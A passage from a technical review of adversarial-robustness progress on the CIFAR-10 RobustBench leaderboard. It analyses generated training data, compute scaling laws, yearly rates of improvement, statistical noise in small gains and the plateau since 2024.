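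Better images account for this gain because they raised accuracy at the same set size and training length, and because the network could keep learning from them for longer. Trained with a million images for 400 epochs, a WRN-70-16 reached 63.58% with DDPM images and 65.54% with EDM images. Moving to the largest sets and 2,000 epochs added another 2.5 points for DDPM and 5.2 for EDM.

Training takes most of the compute. Wang and colleagues report 9.93 minutes per epoch for the WRN-70-16 on eight A100 GPUs, so 2,000 epochs take about two weeks. At the generation speed they report, producing 50 million images on four A100s would take four and a half days.

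The method also worked on CIFAR-100, where it raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 34.64% to 42.67%, well above the 36.88% that a network trained with outside data had reached.

### A modified network

In August 2023 Peng and colleagues, in *Robust Principles*, raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07% by changing the network instead of the images. They looked for design rules that hold across many convolutional networks, and they recommend keeping the depth-to-width ratio within a certain range, starting the network with ordinary overlapping convolutions, and using smooth activation functions. They also add squeeze-and-excitation blocks to the residual blocks. Each squeeze-and-excitation block averages every channel over the whole image, computes a weight for each channel from these averages, and multiplies the channel by its weight, so the network can strengthen some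 features and weaken others for each image.

The WideResNet with these changes, RaWRN-70-16, trained with 50 million generated images, as Wang's network did. Wang's network already had a smooth activation, so the remaining changes account for the gain of 0.38 points. The gain is about three times the spread between Wang's repeated runs of a smaller network, but the comparison uses only one network of each kind.

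### The 73.71 percent network

Bartoldson and colleagues approached the problem as one of budgeting. A given amount of computation can pay for a large network that sees few images or a small one that sees many, and nobody had worked out the best split. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on datasets of up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the test loss under attack:

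$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID of the images. A lower FID reduces $E$, the part of the loss that neither a larger network nor more images can remove, and makes each additional image more useful.

Training takes about $7{,}822\times N\times D$ arithmetic operations. Each training image requires the work of 27 forward passes, and each pass uses about 290 operations per parameter because a convolution reuses every weight at many positions in the image.

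Doubling either $N$ or $D$ doubles the training compute and shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%. Increasing both together, so that the two terms stay about equal, therefore lowers the loss with the least compute. Wang's WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images in training. The formula gives about 0.06 for its network term and 0.11 for its data term, so the network was too large for the number of images it processed.

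To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter WRN-82-8 with the same amount of computation. According to the cost formula, this was enough for about 340 million images instead of 100 million, which made the two terms nearly equal. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy. It beat both Wang's network and Peng's with less than a third of the parameters, so it is also much faster to run. Part of the gain may come from slightly better images.

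The record network used more of everything. It is a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters. The group generated 100 million images with each of three models:

| Generator | Method | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 20 steps | Diffusion | 1.82 |
| PFGM++ | A relative of diffusion based on the physics of electric fields | 1.76 |
| Discriminator guidance | Diffusion, corrected by a second network that separates real from generated images | 1.65 |

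The network trained on 500 million images in total, counting repeats, so many of the 300 million generated images appeared twice. One in eight training images was a CIFAR-10 photograph. If the total includes these photographs, each of the 50,000 appeared about 1,250 times, with a new attack each time. The rest of the recipe, including the TRADES loss with $\beta=5$, ten attack steps and weight averaging, came from Wang and colleagues.

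Its robust accuracy is 73.71% and its clean accuracy is 93.68%. By the formula, training took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, seven times as many as Wang's network. A better division of the same computation had raised robust accuracy 0.9 points above Wang's result, and the sevenfold increase added another 2.1.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on generated images, using 300 million of them once each. It scored 71.7% under AutoAttack, with 93.27% clean accuracy, which made it more robust than any earlier network trained directly on real images. It still depended indirectly on real images because the generators were trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

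All these methods use the diffusion model only to generate training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model. These diffusion features are themselves partly robust, and aligning with them consistently improved adversarial training across settings and datasets.

### Do generated images count as extra data?

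In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, 22 entries have a note about generated images but no extra-data mark. The extra-data column therefore groups the 73.71% network with the Madry network, which was trained only on 50,000 photographs.

The main argument for this rule is that anyone with CIFAR-10's training images and enough computing power can repeat the whole procedure, whereas the Tiny Images collection is no longer available. Wang and colleagues describe generated images as a form of data augmentation, and there is no clear boundary between augmentation and new data. CutMix makes new training images from old ones, as does sampling from a Gaussian fitted to each class, which takes a few dozen lines of code. A diffusion model does the same with far more computation.

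One argument against the rule is that it hides most of the reasons the scores differ. The best network trained without generated or outside images scores 58.09% and ranks 38th, and all 37 networks above it benefited from one or the other. A researcher who improves the loss function but trains on CIFAR-10 alone can't get near the top of this group, however good the idea is, because the top networks were trained with thousands of times as many images and far more computation.

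The generators also bring in some information from outside the 50,000 images, because researchers choose generators and settings by FID, which relies on a network trained on ImageNet. This influence is probably weak, since it affects only a few choices. It would be strong if the generator itself were trained on other photographs. On TinyImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% robust accuracy with a generator trained on that set alone and 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. Both classifiers trained for 400 epochs with a million generated images, though the second used a smaller share of real ones. The CIFAR-10 generators were trained only on CIFAR-10, but a "no external data" label is only as reliable as the account of how the generator was trained.

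RobustBench doesn't apply the rule consistently either. It puts the extra-data mark on its entries for MeanSparse, the added operator that raised AutoAttack scores without adding robustness. The networks those entries modify don't have the mark, and the operator requires no new images.

The no-extra-data label is accurate in the sense that these networks used no additional photographs, but it is of little use for judging training methods, which requires comparing networks trained on similar data. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) modifies the divergence term in TRADES. Its WRN-28-10 reaches 67.73% robust accuracy and Wang's network of the same size reaches 67.31%, both with 20 million generated images, so the new loss adds about 0.4 points. With CIFAR-10 alone, the same loss reaches 57.09% on a WRN-34-10, so the generated images add more than ten points.

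## The yearly rate of real improvement

The record rose from 44.04% in June 2017 to 73.71% in April 2024, a gain of 29.67 points in six years and ten months, or 4.3 points a year. RobustBench lists nothing higher, so the average falls to 3.5 points a year if counted to December 2025. It is 3.4 if counted to April 2026, the date of the latest copy of the leaderboard.

### Fast months and flat years

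Hardly any year looked like the average.

| Period | Record at the end | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to May 2019 | 59.53% | 15.49 | 8.1 |
| May 2019 to September 2020 | 60.04% | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 5.83 | one paper |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| March 2021 to January 2023 | 66.56% | 0 | 0 |
| February 2023 | 70.69% | 4.13 | one paper |
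| February 2023 to April 2024 | 73.71% | 3.02 | 2.6 |
| April 2024 to April 2026 | 73.71% | 0 | 0 |

Even the 8.1 points a year at the top is misleading, because the record rose unevenly. It did not change for 19 months after the Madry paper, and then three papers raised it by 15.49 points between January and May 2019. It also did not change for 23 months from March 2021, or for 24 months from April 2024. These three periods make up 66 of the 106 months between June 2017 and April 2026.

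Four papers account for 23.61 of the 29.67 points gained, or 80%. TRADES added 9.04 points, Gowal's group added 5.83 with larger networks, Carmon's group added 4.61 with extra photographs, and Wang's group added 4.13 with better generated images.

The record has had few large jumps, so its average yearly gain depends heavily on the period measured. It rose by almost 11 points a year from December 2018 to December 2020, 2.9 points a year from May 2019 to April 2024, and 2.0 points a year from May 2019 to April 2026.

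### The same history as robust error

Percentage points understate late progress, because a network that already withstands attacks on 70% of the images has fewer failures left to fix. Robust error fell from 55.96% to 26.29%, a relative fall of about 10% a year if measured to April 2024, or 8% a year if measured to April 2026.

The latest record, set by Bartoldson's network, was 2.64 points above the previous one. That gain was little more than half of Carmon's in 2019, but it removed a similar share of the remaining errors, 9.1% compared with 10.2%. Progress still slowed, with robust error falling by about 16% a year up to May 2019 and by about 8% a year from then to April 2024. In percentage points, the yearly improvement fell by almost two thirds.

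### The same 50,000 photographs

The rise in record robust accuracy comes from both better methods and more training data. The rise is much smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The table lists the main improvements for these networks.

| Date | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | WRN-34-10 | 44.04% |
| January 2019 | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% |
| April 2020 | WRN-34-10 | 56.17% |
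| October 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% |
| November 2021 | WRN-34-20 | 57.71% |
| 2022 | WRN-34-10 | 58.04% |
| 2024 | WRN-34-20 | 58.09% |

This series rose by 2.3 points a year from January 2019 to October 2020. It has gained 0.95 points in the five and a half years since, or less than 0.2 a year. If the unlisted 60.07% that Rebuffi's group measured in March 2021 is included, the later gain is 2.93 points, all of it in the first five months.

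Larger networks explain little of the rise in robust accuracy. The WRN-34-10 from 2022 has the same design as the Madry network, but it has higher robust accuracy than the WRN-70-16 from 2020, which has several times as many parameters.

Part of the early rise wasn't new either. The 2017 method reaches 52.19% on the 2017 network when researchers train it with the weight decay and stopping point that Pang and colleagues used in 2020. The total of 29.67 points then splits roughly as follows:

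- 8.15 points from training the 2017 method properly.
- 5.90 points from later methods and somewhat larger networks, on the same 50,000 photographs.
- 15.62 points from extra or generated images, together with the larger networks and longer training that make use of them.

Each change's share of the improvement depends on the order in which the changes are counted, because a better loss or a larger network adds a different amount of robust accuracy when there are more training images. But more than half of the total came with new images. Changing the loss or the training procedure on a fixed dataset, as most papers do, accounts for about a fifth.

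### The same network

A WRN-28-10 has a tenth as many parameters as the current record network. Several groups trained networks of this size with whatever images they had, so the series shows the gains in robust accuracy from better data and training without larger networks.

| Date | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 500,000 real | 62.76% |
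| October 2021 | 100 million generated | 63.38% |
| February 2023 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
| May 2023 | 20 million generated | 67.73% |

The leaderboard now lists the last network under NeurIPS 2024, but an older copy on Carlini's website dates it to May 2023.

The WRN-28-10 series gained 8.20 points in four years, or about two a year, while the record rose by 11.16 points, or 2.8 a year. The May 2019 record was also set by a WRN-28-10, so about a quarter of the record's later gain came from moving to larger networks, and a network of the original size could achieve the rest. No WRN-28-10 on the leaderboard has beaten 67.73% since, so the series' rate falls to 1.2 points a year if measured through April 2026.

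The computation used for training grew even though the network stayed the same. Carmon's training run processed about 10 million images, counting repeats, and the run that reached 67.31% processed 120 million. Both used the TRADES loss, so the later network took roughly twelve times as much computation. The series therefore measures the combined effect of images, computing time and better ideas about training.

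### The rate that published claims imply

By each paper's own evaluation, the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding at ICLR 2018 would still be the record, and the rate of improvement since then would be zero. The comparison is more useful without that claim.

| Date | Highest claim | Highest best-known score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 45.8% (Madry's group) | 44.04% |
| September 2019 | 68.7% (adversarial interpolation) | 59.53% |
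| June 2024 | 75.28% (MeanSparse) | 73.71% |

Claimed robust accuracy rose by 10.2 points a year until September 2019 and by 1.4 points a year afterwards. Re-measured accuracy rose by 6.9 and then 3.0 points a year. The claims overstated early progress by about half and then understated later progress by about half, because genuine methods took more than three years to match an earlier score that was false.

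Over the full seven years, both columns average about 4.2 points a year, because the first and last claims were each less than two points above the best-known record of their time. But the columns differ in the years between. In 2021, someone following the claims would have concluded that the field had stalled for two years, when the re-measured record had just risen by seven points.

### How much of a small step is noise

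Three of the nine steps in the record are smaller than one point, and several kinds of chance can produce differences of that size.

The test set has only 10,000 images. If they are a random draw from all images of the same kind, and the network's true robust accuracy is $p$, the measured score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10{,}000}} .$$

A robust accuracy of 72% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.45 points. If evaluators tested two such networks on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.64 points. In August 2023, Peng and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07% by modifying Wang's network design. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets, chance could easily explain this gain of 0.38 points.

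The leaderboard tests every network on the same images, and an image that is hard for one network is usually hard for others. Images that are hard for both cancel out when two networks are compared. If only the new network withstands the attack on $b$ images, and only the old one on $c$ images, the gain is $b-c$ images, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$.

Wang's network withstands the attack on 7,069 images and Peng's on 7,107, a gain of 38. The leaderboard gives only these totals, not the number of images on which the two networks disagree. If they disagree on 1,000 images, the standard error is 32 images and the gain is 1.2 standard errors. If they disagree on 300, the standard error is 17 and the gain is 2.2 standard errors. The gain passes the usual threshold of two standard errors only if the networks disagree on at most about 360 images, and so share about 94% or more of their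 failures. That is possible for two similar networks with similar training data, but the published scores aren't enough to show that it's true here.

A paired comparison treats both networks as fixed, but training the same network again from a different random start gives a slightly different score. A claim about a method has to allow for this variation too. Wang's five runs of a WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Rebuffi's ten runs without extra images had standard deviations of 0.39 points with ordinary crops and 0.24 points with CutMix.

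Training methods that use less compute appear to vary as much or more. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives AutoAttack scores for a WRN-28-10 trained with one-step attacks, with a spread of 0.37 to 0.68 points over three runs at 2/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives 40.23% ± 0.33 for a small network trained with the free method at 8/255.

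If the large record networks vary as little as Wang's five runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and a step of 0.38 points is probably real. If they vary by 0.24 points, training the same network twice would produce a difference of about that size.

Recording only the best of many attempts biases the results upwards. If ten groups train networks of equal true quality, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the best score will be about 0.37 points above the average. This matters most for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, where the ten highest scores lie between 56.82% and 58.09%. The maximum would rise as more networks were tested even if none of them was truly better, and this probably explains some of the 0.95 points gained since 2020.

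Everyone has also used the same 10,000 test images since 2017. Researchers keep the settings that score well on them, so the settings slowly adapt to these images. In the one direct measurement above, Rice and colleagues found that choosing the stopping epoch on test images inflated accuracy by 0.2 points. Years of other choices may have added more. Most of this bias affects all recent networks alike, so it inflates their scores more than the differences between them.

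The largest uncertainty may be whether published training recipes can be reproduced. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, rebuilt the training setup that Gowal's group used for a WRN-70-16 with a million generated images. Their network reached 59.92% robust accuracy, 3.66 points below the published 63.58%, and they couldn't find the cause after checking the code, architecture and settings. The gap is almost ten times the 2023 step. It doesn't cast doubt on the scores of networks whose weights the leaderboard's maintainers have tested, but it means a method's published gain may depend on details that the paper leaves out.

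None of this changes the overall rate. The standard error of the difference between 44.04% and 73.71% is at most about 0.7 points, or 0.1 points a year. The small steps of 2020, 2021 and 2023 add up to 1.58 points, and removing them would change the dates of some gains but not the total. The April 2024 gain of 2.64 points amounts to 264 images, which would be four standard errors even if the two models had been evaluated on separate test sets.

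### The position since April 2024

The leaderboard copy of April 2026 has no entry from 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the leaderboard in July 2026 and found the same 98 defended networks, the most recent from 2024.

A top score can stay unchanged because nobody has done better or because nobody has submitted anything. An entire track has gone well over a year without a new entry at any rank, which suggests that a lack of submissions is at least part of the reason. RobustBench depends on researchers to submit their networks, and most of those who work on small networks or low-compute training have no reason to.

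Bunzel ranks networks by their AutoAttack scores and so still names the modified MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, as the most robust on this benchmark, although RobustBench had already lowered that score to 73.10% with a better-suited attack. Other attacks have lowered the scores of four of Bunzel's top ten networks, but only the one with the neural-ODE layer would drop out of the top ten as a result.

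Recent papers outside the leaderboard don't clearly improve on 73.71%. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes a defence that cleans each image before an ordinary or robust classifier labels it. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the paper describes its best results as generally on par with the best methods that don't use Carmon's extra photographs. A 2024 method in its comparison reaches 73.05%, with 90.04% clean accuracy. Both methods would need to be tested with an attack built for the whole cleaning procedure before their robust accuracy could be compared with 73.71%, because earlier purification claims failed under such attacks.

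Much of the other recent work reports accuracy far below the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests plug-in modules for adversarially trained networks. On a WRN-34-10, one competing module from 2026 reaches 48.10% under AutoAttack, about five points less than TRADES reached on the same architecture in 2019. The paper's own module raises a ResNet-18 by 4.99 points over the unmodified network on a combined measure of several attacks. Pang and colleagues got 5.76 points on a WRN-34-10 from weight decay alone, so a gain of this size is hard to interpret without knowing how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

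Any future improvement will also have to be measured on the full test. On a shortened test like the one in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a network would need about 74.2% robust accuracy to match the record.

### Published explanations for the slow pace

Debenedetti and colleagues set out to learn how far more computation could carry adversarial training. They trained 320 networks, in four sizes from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million generated images. For each level of computation they kept the best AutoAttack score and fitted a curve:

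$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{operations})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computation, and electricity use grows almost in proportion to computation.

The curve is a poor guide to the record, though. The study's best network reached only 60.14%, and its generated images were a set of one million from the older diffusion model. A larger network gains little without new images. Ten months before the study appeared, Wang's network had already reached 70.69% with 50 million better images and nowhere near a millionfold increase in computation. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the returns to computation were much better with generated images than without.

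Their other main result agrees with the history above. They trained a second model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings, and the most useful inputs were whether training used generated images, the loss and the number of parameters. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images, but adding those images made both matter less and network size matter more.

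Bartoldson's formula also predicts that halving both its network term and its data term would take 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and therefore about 365 times as much computation. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found similar diminishing returns in a different kind of test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, they subjected 36 ImageNet models to masks, style changes and other visible alterations, and found that robustness grew only with the logarithm of training data and model size.

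Cost alone can't explain why nobody has passed 73.71%. The last sevenfold increase in training computation raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, and another would bring the total to about $10^{22}$ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that Llama 7B, a small language model, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, which by their rule took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations. Many companies could therefore afford a run that would probably raise the record by a point or two. They have had little reason to, since it would only slightly improve the classification of 32-by-32 photographs.

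Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that researchers' attention has moved from small bounded changes to attacks on large language models. They describe robustness to such changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and blame the slow progress partly on evaluations that lack rigour. In their view the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attempt to make a chatbot produce harmful text lacks the fixed budget and clear criterion of success that an image attack has. They recommend continued work on narrow, formal problems of the older kind because researchers can at least measure progress on them.

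Their position paper relies on case studies and doesn't measure a rate. "Slow" fairly describes 4.3 points a year on a task that people find easy. Poor evaluation is a less convincing explanation for slow progress after 2020. Every record since October 2020 came with an AutoAttack score that later tests have barely changed, yet those years contain the two longest flat stretches.

### Clean accuracy over the same years

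Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy over the whole record, from 87.14% for the Madry network to 93.68% for the current record network, or about one point a year. The overall gain in robustness therefore didn't come at the expense of clean accuracy, as it did in early defences. Clean error fell from 12.86% to 6.32%, and robust error fell by almost the same proportion. Boundary error, which is robust error minus clean error, shrank from 43.10 to 19.97 points.

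Clean accuracy rose unevenly. TRADES lowered it to 84.92%, and the record-holding model's clean accuracy passed 90% only in October 2020, with larger networks and extra training photographs.

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 98 defended networks with that of ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reaches 99.50%, while the defended networks average 87.49%, a gap of 12.01 points. For the ten defended networks with the highest AutoAttack scores, the gap is 5.85 points. The smallest gap, 4.27 points, belongs to a mixture of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

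| Year on the leaderboard | Defended networks, mean clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | 6.43 |
| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | 12.38 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | 14.94 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | 11.11 |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | 12.00 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | 6.34 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | 8.08 |

The small gap for 2018 is an artefact, because the best ordinary classifier by then was better than 93.57%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reported 95.83% accuracy (4.17% clean error) in 2016. Bunzel takes the reference scores from a list with only 20 to 22 entries for CIFAR-10 and acknowledges that its curators have trimmed it. The 2023 average covers four networks, all trained with generated images.

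The gap in clean accuracy between a defended network and the best classifier of any kind reflects differences in architecture and training data as well as adversarial training. Against normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap on this benchmark is 7.59 points. Bunzel had an exact match for only 41 of 96 networks and used a related design for the others. No normally trained version of the record network has been published, but a normally trained WRN-28-10 has about 96% clean accuracy. By this comparison, the loss in clean accuracy has fallen from about eight points in 2017 to between two and three.

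### The estimated limit near 90 percent

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in two ways that the highest achievable robust accuracy on this benchmark is near 90%. Their formula predicts that some loss would remain even with unlimited computation and generated images as good as real ones, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. The three human raters who labelled the record network's failures scored 90.46% on average. The formula predicts that matching them would take around $10^{30}$ operations, 700 million times what the record network used. Both figures are uncertain. The formula extrapolates far beyond any network the group trained, and its accuracies come from a PGD attack that usually gives about a point more than AutoAttack. A second version of the formula also gave a somewhat higher irreducible loss. Three raters from one research group can't represent people in general, and because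 the images came from attacks on a network, the human study doesn't measure how people would do against changes designed to fool them. Discarding the 727 images the group judged invalid raises the record network's score to 79.49% and the raters' average to 96.46%, so the gap stays at 17 points.
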